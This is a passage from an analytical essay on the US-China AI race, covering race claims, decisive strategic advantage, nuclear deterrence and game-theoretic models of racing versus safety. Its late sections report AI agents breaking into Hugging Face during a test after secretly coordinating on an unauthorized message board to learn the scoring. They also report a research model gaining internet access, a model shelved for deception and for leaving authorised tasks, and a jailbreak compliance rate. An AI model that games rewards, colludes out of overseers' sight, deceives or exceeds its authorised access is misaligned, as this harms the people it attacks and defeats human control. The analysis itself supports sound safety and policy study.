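Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the claim of a Chinese race to superintelligence for lasting world dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race.

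Rendall and colleagues agree, and add that groups with inside information and something to gain from confrontation have exaggerated foreign threats before. Around 1960, for example, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet arsenal. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion fits the public evidence on the Chinese government. It fits Chinese companies less well, because Wu named superintelligence as a goal in his speech in Hangzhou, and Zhipu became interested in self-improvement without American lobbying. The main claim American commentators have added is that China would use superintelligence to dominate the world.

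Chan's alternative, that the two countries are running different races, has wide support. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued for it in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives two reasons, constraints on Chinese industry and the government's policy focus. If the shortage of chips is the main reason, China might join a race to AGI as soon as Huawei can make enough of them. If policy is the main reason, more chips might simply mean more robots and cheaper software. Beijing's lack of enthusiasm for the H200 suggests that policy matters a good deal, since buying the chips would have eased the shortage.

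The two sides are close in capability even if their goals differ. Moonshot's best model is about three months behind the frontier, whether the company is trying to build superintelligence or only to attract more customers.

Others think the contest is real. Zhou Li describes an escalating "model race" and says every major country sees AI as a way to take the lead in future development. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls China an "aggressive fast follower" and expects the rivalry to have enormous consequences, although he doubts that either country will get far enough ahead to dominate. Opinion in the United States may also be shifting. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several experts insisted "for a long time" that China was not "AGI-pilled".

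There is plenty of evidence that companies are racing, but less that states are. Chinese state support goes mainly to chips, robots and the spread of AI, and Alibaba and Moonshot would have to hurry to keep up with DeepSeek even if the two countries were not competing. The American government says it is racing for leadership in AI but only sometimes acts on this. The Chinese government wants to be strong and self-sufficient in AI and has shown no public sign of a plan to reach superintelligence first.

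### How belief in a race can create one

Arbel and Tokson suggest that the idea of an AI race, even if it is false, may be a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. They expect this to happen through the security dilemma. If China speeds up in response to American spending, that seems to confirm the American belief in a race.

Two governments that would both prefer mutual restraint could still end up in a race, even if each thinks the other will probably hold back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government assigns a value of 4 to both holding back, 3 to racing while the other holds back, 2 to both racing, and 0 to holding back while the other races. If a government thinks the other will race with probability p, holding back has an expected value of 4(1 − p), and racing has an expected value of 3(1 − p) + 2p. Racing is the better choice when p is more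 than one third, so both governments could choose to race if each saw a 40% chance that the other had started.

Something similar has already happened with chips, where American fear of China's progress made China work harder. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, shocked the Chinese system and made self-sufficiency a priority.

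Thompson often hears the argument about AI safety that the United States can't slow down because China won't. This argument equates refusing to slow down with speeding up. If China kept to its present pace, a two-month American pause would shrink a three-month lead to one month, but if China were racing, the United States might lose its lead during the same pause. Americans who wrongly believe that China is racing will reject pauses that would leave the United States ahead.

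Better information about China would help only if both governments prefer restraint. If racing while the other holds back were worth 5 in the example instead of 3, racing would be the better choice at every value of p, so nothing a government learned about its rival would change its decision.

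## What being first would be worth

Racing while a rival holds back makes sense only if the winner gains more than it would from mutual restraint. The largest gain anyone has proposed is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014) and defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination".

Being the strongest country is not enough. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it still did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or from testing a bomb of its own. The argument that AI could give its owner more than the bomb did has four steps:

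1. AI systems take over AI research.
2. Progress speeds up in an intelligence explosion.
3. A small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability.
4. The leader turns its capability into military and economic power before anyone catches up.

Many people who accept the first two steps reject the last one.

### The intelligence explosion

AI systems already do part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, which speeds up its work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its programming tool, and each employee produces about eight times as much code. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says each version of Claude could in future build the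 next without human involvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

Writing code eight times faster speeds up research by less than eight times, because programming is only part of the work. Suppose programming takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, while the other half stays the same. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of the original time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI can't speed up a share b of the work, the overall gain can't exceed 1/b. A tenfold gain therefore requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work, including the experiments, which need chips as well as ideas.

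Many experts think a gain of that size is possible. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the participants in the 2023 survey of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. But nobody has measured how fast research goes when AI does nearly all of it, so the tenfold figure is only an example.

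Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its research becomes ten times faster. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made 30 months' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rival cuts the lead to one month by copying, the leader makes only ten months' worth.

| Lead at the start | Research 3 times faster | 10 times faster | 80 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months' worth | 10 months' worth | 80 months' worth |
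| 3 months | 9 months' worth | 30 months' worth | 20 years' worth |
| 2 years | 6 years' worth | 20 years' worth | 160 years' worth |

After that the rival speeds up too. If its research also becomes ten times faster, the gap stays at 30 months' worth of progress, and the rival reaches each new level three months after the leader. The gap keeps growing only if the leader keeps accelerating or the rival gets a smaller boost. China could plausibly get a smaller boost, since it has about a seventh of America's compute. If its research became five times faster, it would make 15 months' worth of progress in the next three months while the leader made another 30, and the gap would widen to 45.

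### The case for keeping a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for American dominance in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI by about 2027 and AI vastly more intelligent than humans about a year later, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. He models what would follow on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons he considers 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

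Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, making progress slightly more than ten times faster. At ten times the old speed, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress, about the gap in the Gulf War. A lead of three months would equal two and a half years, and armies with a gap that small have often fought to a stalemate. For three months to equal 20 years, research would have to go 80 times faster. Aschenbrenner still thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because it could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is superhuman enough to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking.

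Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made a similar case since 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes at length, he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in AI, use it to achieve "robust military superiority", and share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. In January 2025, he added in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that a temporary lead might become durable because AI systems can help make smarter AI systems. If both the United States and China had powerful AI, he thought China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses.

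According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote a year later that such AI could arrive within one to two years and might be the most serious national security threat in a century. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he has since compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Those armies are about 500 years apart, so a three-year gap would be equivalent only if progress became almost 170 times faster.

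Anthropic's *2028* (2026) has a more modest aim, an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It explains how a lead in compute could grow by itself, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. But it objects to the word "race", because a race has a finish line and Anthropic expects a continuing contest. The leader would have to keep defending its position, which a country with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to do.

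Aschenbrenner and Anthropic also want a lead for safety. Aschenbrenner would "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure that humans can control the new systems. With a two-year lead, the United States would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but with a two-month lead it would be four months behind, so he expects that it would not pause.

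The leader in AGI development can't use the same months both to pause and to advance. If research is going ten times faster than before, a six-month pause gives up 60 months' worth of progress at the earlier pace, and a government that wanted its lead for military dominance would be reluctant to give up that much. A large lead makes it possible to pause and stay ahead, but the leader may not choose to do so.

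Aschenbrenner would have the United States use what remained of its lead to make a deal with China. Once China could see that it was going to lose, the United States would promise to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the technology's spread. He thinks a treaty before then is "fanciful", because either side could gain too much by breaking it. This part of his plan depends on politics, and a later review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds his forecasts less convincing on political coalitions than on computing and energy.

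### Bottlenecks and leaks

James Fearon, a political scientist, objects mainly to the step from capability to power. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers everything from current AI to superintelligence. He points out that if an AI system had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, people would still have to build factories, settle thousands of small decisions and teach an army to use the swarm. Many of those decisions involve people who want different things, and more intelligence doesn't remove their disagreement.

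The time needed to build factories can cancel much of the leader's gain. Suppose AI designs a new drone in a week instead of a year, but the factory takes 18 months to build. A rival that gets equally good AI three months later can start its own factory then, so its drones arrive about three months after the leader's, even though the leader was 30 months ahead in AI research.

Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the factories, and that the leader's economy might then grow by tens of percent a year. But he allows up to a decade for the leader's output to dwarf its rivals', and a lead of a few months may not last that long. Hacking is more likely to bring quick results because it needs no factories. In 2025, Mateusz doubted that AI would transform attacks on well-guarded targets. He cited Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, because it took years of preparation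 and extensive intelligence about the site. There is less reason for that doubt now. Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into an attack by itself, although an attacker would still need to know a lot about a target that is cut off from the internet.

If China stole a copy of the first AI system able to do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion almost at once, and the lead, 30 months' worth of progress in the example, would shrink to almost nothing. Aschenbrenner accepts this, which is why he wants American companies to tighten their security. He thinks a spy could pass on the most important algorithms in a one-hour call. China would have fewer chips to run the system on, but Aschenbrenner says it might make up for that by being less cautious.

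### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

China has nuclear weapons, so an American advantage could be decisive only if it protected the United States from them. Aschenbrenner thinks it would. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and factories that produce thousands of interceptors for every missile.

Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. The leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody could test it beforehand. Suppose there were 200 targets and a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The attacker would destroy all 200 only 13% of the time (0.99^200), and on average two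 weapons would survive, which could destroy two cities.

The defender can also make the problem harder by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and moving its launchers according to coin tosses, which no AI could predict. Fearon mentions a suggestion that submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. Even a perfect missile shield might not protect the attacker, since smugglers already get huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries and might do the same with small nuclear bombs.

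He uses North Korea to show what this means for a country far behind. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's enormous advantage has not forced North Korea to give them up. If nuclear weapons continued to deter invasion, the United States could not invade China even if the American economy grew tenfold.

The disagreement depends largely on timing. Aschenbrenner writes about finding existing submarines, and Fearon about what a government would do once it thought its submarines were no longer safe. New submarines take years to build, so a leader that moved within months might catch its rival unprepared. But the rival could arrange decoys and better-protected communications more quickly, and the leader would have to build its millions of drones in the same few months. Fearon's case seems stronger unless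 AI can disable nuclear forces through software alone or, as he concedes, manipulate the people who control them. Even then, the plan would be untested, and the leader could lose cities to retaliation if it failed.

Fearon worries more about dangers that being first would do little to prevent. If AGI helped small groups make biological weapons, terrorists could threaten the United States whether or not it was ahead of China.

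### Power at home

The people who controlled a superintelligence could also use it against their own country. Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator might use robot police that obey every order and AI that watches every citizen, so that neither a coup nor a popular uprising could succeed. The US government could use the same technology this way, though he hopes the American constitutional tradition would prevent it.

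Amodei fears that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to governments or companies, including his own. Soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, but a fully automated drone army might not. He therefore wants to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and suggests that courts or a legal panel could hold an off switch for them elsewhere.

This objection applies even if the first three steps and the military part of the fourth are correct. The usual reason for wanting America to win is to protect democracy from an authoritarian China. Winning would do little to protect democracy if it put a few American officials or executives beyond anyone's control.

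### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it dangerous to the country that races. They take two assumptions from people who favour a race: that the first state to build a superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival.

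On these assumptions, the United States has a reason to hurry. But China has as much reason to see the American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If the United States survived that danger, it would have a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces. The system could also defeat the American armed forces if humans lost control of it. If humans kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans.

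Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage makes a loss of control both worse and more likely, though they don't estimate how likely it is. To beat every army and every other AI system in the world, a superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

They see three ways to race without a serious risk of war, each with a problem. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have less reason to. The United States might keep its project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Or China might hold off attacking because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the research, but that would give it more reason to attack.

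Racing can be dangerous and still be the better choice. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, it would do better to hold back. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about inspections because the data centres are so large, and they conclude that both countries would prefer an agreement they could check.

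Aschenbrenner accepts many of the same dangers. He expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first and thinks the winner of a close race might barely survive it. His solution is a lead so large that China gives up. Katzke and Futerman doubt China would wait quietly while such a lead grew. They add that if the lead grew slowly, Chinese developers would have time to adopt the same advances.

### If the advantage is large but not decisive

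A large advantage in AI would still be useful. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better AI could help a country take territory its enemy would not risk a nuclear war to keep. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The leading country could also expect faster economic growth and more influence over other countries.

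Only part of The Manhattan Trap's argument is weaker in this case. China would have less reason to risk a war over an American project that left its nuclear deterrent intact, unless its leaders mistook a large advantage for a decisive one. The danger of losing control of an AI system would remain because, as Mateusz points out, the system could do catastrophic damage even if it couldn't deliver victory to its owner. Much of the danger at home would also remain, since a group planning a coup has to overcome its own country's police and army and doesn't need a defence against Chinese missiles.

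If the advantage of being first were not decisive, the reward for racing would shrink much more than these dangers. Mateusz doubts that the United States would use such an advantage to stop China from catching up. The United States did not launch a nuclear attack on Moscow in the 1950s or strike Pyongyang in the early 2000s, though it was far stronger than either rival. If the leader did not stop its rival, its advantage would last only until the rival caught up. The argument for an all-out race therefore depends on the advantage being decisive, but most of the argument against racing holds either way.

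The case for a modest lead is stronger because it doesn't depend on domination. A lead of a few months was enough to improve the security of the Firefox browser. Its makers had Mythos Preview before any Chinese developer had a comparable model, and according to Anthropic, they used it to fix more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025.

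## How racing affects safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of that lead for safety work. If a developer spends another month testing a model, or retraining one that failed its tests, its rivals have a month to catch up. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this tradeoff. The results differ on whether a country could gain by holding back alone, mainly because the researchers make different assumptions about whose carelessness causes a disaster.

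### Racing to the precipice

Later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

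A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D, which gives it a payoff of just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It stays behind as long as

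s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which means s ≤ D/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to min(1, D/e), which is also the paper's result. If it took more precautions than that, the follower would overtake it by taking fewer.

With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows s = 0.2. The follower then gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 by waiting and no more than 0.1 by overtaking, so it waits. The leader wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 allows s = 0.8, which cuts that chance to 20%, and a lead of 0.5 is enough for total safety.

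Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. The formula uses the follower's enmity because the follower decides whether to overtake. If the United States is ahead, the level of safety it can maintain without being overtaken depends on how much China fears an American victory. Washington can influence that fear through what it says it would do with its lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

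They also calculated how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
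| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. If they know one another's capabilities, a leader that is barely ahead cuts its precautions. If each knows only its own, a weak team takes big risks in the hope of winning. In the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, but this can reverse when enmity is higher or capability matters more. Publishing estimates of the lag between American and Chinese models could therefore raise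 or lower the danger. These results don't cover the effect of knowing whether a rival intends to race.

The model can't be used to calculate how much safety a three-month lead allows, because nobody knows how to convert months into its units. It also assumes that all safety work holds a developer back, but some of it helps sales, because a company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to follow instructions.

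### When holding back pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) examines whether countries would choose to race at all. In this RAND model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or a faster one with less effort to reduce risks. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

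Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This raises its expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers it by c. If the gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If c is greater, they are in a coordination game, where each does better by matching the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

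For example, let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, so that the gain from accelerating is 2. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Who accelerates | Payoff if c = 1 | Payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 6 | 6 |
| Only this country | 7 | 5 |
| Both countries | 5 | 3 |
| Only the rival | 3 | 1 |

Here, c is the harm both countries suffer if either one accelerates. With c = 1, a country always does better to accelerate. With c = 3, it does better to hold back if its rival holds back, but to accelerate if its rival accelerates. Even if c were 1,000, a country would do better to accelerate once its rival had, because both countries would suffer the harm anyway.

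Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly whether to accelerate, while earning money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works best while AGI seems far away and careful development is profitable, because cheating would put many years of those profits at risk. It weakens as AGI gets closer, so restraint is easier to establish early. It also works only if each country can detect that the other has accelerated. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents another RAND model, similarly finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

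Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find more room for restraint. In their model a country can race to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI completely safe. With s for its own safety level (0.85 or 1) and s′ for its rival's, a country's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

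A safe win is worth 1. W is the winner's advantage, and when W = 1 the loser gets nothing. C is the harm a catastrophe does to both countries, which can be much greater than 1. A country's chance of winning depends on both countries' capabilities, which countries race, and σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build a superintelligence.

If the countries are equally capable, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. For these values, the formulas give two thresholds for C, above which a country does better to pause.

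| Case, with equal capabilities | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize: W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty: W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

If a government considered human extinction ten times as bad as winning was good, it would therefore pause in all three cases, whatever its rival did. In RAND's model, no harm is great enough to make a government pause regardless of what its rival does.

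The two models' results differ because they make different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety level matters, so a country that pauses alone might win and prevent a catastrophe. In RAND's model, one accelerating country inflicts the full harm on both, even if the careful country wins. If Roussel's model used RAND's rule, the right-hand column of the table would disappear, because pausing alone would lower a country's chance of winning without making it safer.

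Which rule is more realistic depends on the danger. If the first superintelligence escapes human control, the loser's precautions are irrelevant. A war over the race would hurt both countries, whoever was ahead. In an intermediate case, the loser finishes its own superintelligence soon after the winner, which seems likely when the lag is only three months. If each careless project had an independent 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance from two would be 28%, so one country's restraint would still cut the danger almost in half.

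Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the thresholds as fear of AI grows. They cite polls, warnings from researchers, and government measures from 2023 and 2024. The polls are better support than the measures, since Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, on his first day back in office. A country that "pauses" in their sense can still win, so their pause resembles slow, careful development more than a ban.

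### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind: 4 for racing alone, 3 each if nobody races, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 if both race, because they think supporters underestimate the dangers, for three reasons.

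Solving alignment would prevent only some of the possible catastrophes. A perfectly obedient AI could still help a small group seize power or frighten a rival into a preventive war. Companies and governments could also hand over decisions to obedient systems one at a time until people no longer controlled much.

A race also leaves less time to address these dangers through laws, treaties and new institutions, which take years to build. Faster AI research doesn't speed up political deliberation, and a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

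Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute an argument often made by supporters of safety research, that slowing AI development would slow their research because it needs the newest models. They answer that much of this research consists of finding out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. A race also shortens the time available for research on each model. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation, and to use it in their safety work, before a more capable one replaces it.

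They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Racing is then no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing gives a payoff of 1 and restraint gives 0. A country whose choice had no influence on its rival would therefore do better to race if it saw any chance that the rival would.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a country's decision to race influences whether its rival races, and their case depends heavily on this. Suppose racing made the rival certain to race too, so that racing was worth 1. Holding back would be worth 3(1 − q), where q is the chance that the rival races anyway, so it would be the better choice if q was below two thirds. They leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they consider that situation unrealistic.

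Rendall and colleagues worry about the least cautious developer. If ten developers disagree about whether a system is safe to build, the most optimistic will build it, and may well be wrong. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects were far from the frontier, but the leading developers also disagree about safety.

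### Whether a slower leader helps the careless

The usual argument against a careful developer slowing down is that someone less careful will take the lead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this could be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or China, though people most often mean China.

Roussel and colleagues' model includes a situation like this, which they call "subversion". The leader pauses and the follower races at costs from about 1.4 to 3.6, if the leader's advantage is 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The leader's pause raises the follower's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, because the leader still usually wins and its AI is then safe.

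The reply is stronger if the follower is much more careless than the leader. Suppose the chances of winning are the same as before, but a racing leader has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and the follower a 40% chance. The overall chance is about 9% if both race and 15% if the leader pauses. So the argument depends on how much worse the follower's safety practices are, as well as on how close the follower is.

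It also assumes that the rival keeps its speed when the leader slows down. But a Chinese developer that gets some of its progress from copying American models would slow down too. A leader can also make its rivals more careful. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think countries have the same reason to share methods for controlling AI, since no government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence.

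### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Leading American developers have written responses to competitors into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

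Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If a rival was about to pass a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it promised to press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted similar ones.

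These clauses make some sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already download a model that designs viruses gains little from a second one. They make much less sense for loss of control, because every uncontrolled system adds another chance of catastrophe. They also let the least careful developer weaken everyone else's standards. A Chinese or American company could do this by publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

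In February 2026, according to TIME, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The new policy commits it to delaying development if its leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It therefore gives the least protection in a close race, when the danger is greatest. The policy is close to the behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts, in which a developer takes more precautions when it is ahead.

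### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in the summer and autumn of 2026 fits the models less well. In July, its AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. Rendall and colleagues cite the case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get a reward.

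On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

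During the second pause, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

These decisions visibly weakened OpenAI's competitive position. In October, K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, overtook GPT-6 Astra, the model that GPT-6.1 would have replaced, on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and by 17 November Artificial Analysis ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot was ahead of OpenAI on this index for less than a month and never ranked first, because Anthropic held that position.

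OpenAI stopped for eleven days and gave up a finished model, which a company in a desperate race would not have done. But it had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had already attacked another company, and customers have little use for a model that deceives them. Both pauses followed failures, so they show that OpenAI will stop once something has gone wrong. They are weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger before anything had gone wrong.

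### The accord of September 2026

Two days before OpenAI's second pause ended, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The executives at the meeting included Elon Musk, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

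Trump signed his executive order on "Super Intelligence" the same day, but *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) describes the accord as a separate document. The order changes the government's vocabulary, so the safety promises are all in the accord.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

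An agreement among competitors could solve part of the problem. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if every team raises its safety level by the same amount, the order of the teams stays the same and the chance of disaster falls. American companies could all test for an extra month without losing ground to one another. But each would gain by quietly testing for less, so someone has to check that they comply. Independent auditors could do this if they published their findings. A company that polices itself can't reassure its rivals, and Abraham and colleagues' model suggests that a developer that expects its rivals to cheat will cheat too.

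### Safety testing by Chinese developers

The claim that a slower America would give the lead to a less careful developer needs evidence about Chinese practices. Chinese companies have published less about safety than the leading American ones. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced AI, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu an F for safety. No American company got more than a C+. The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, and it is less customary for Chinese companies to publish their own safety policies.

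Outside tests also found weaker safeguards in DeepSeek's models than in American ones. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's safest model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. That month DeepSeek published its own safety tests with its *Nature* paper on R1 and acknowledged that jailbreaks made the model considerably less safe.

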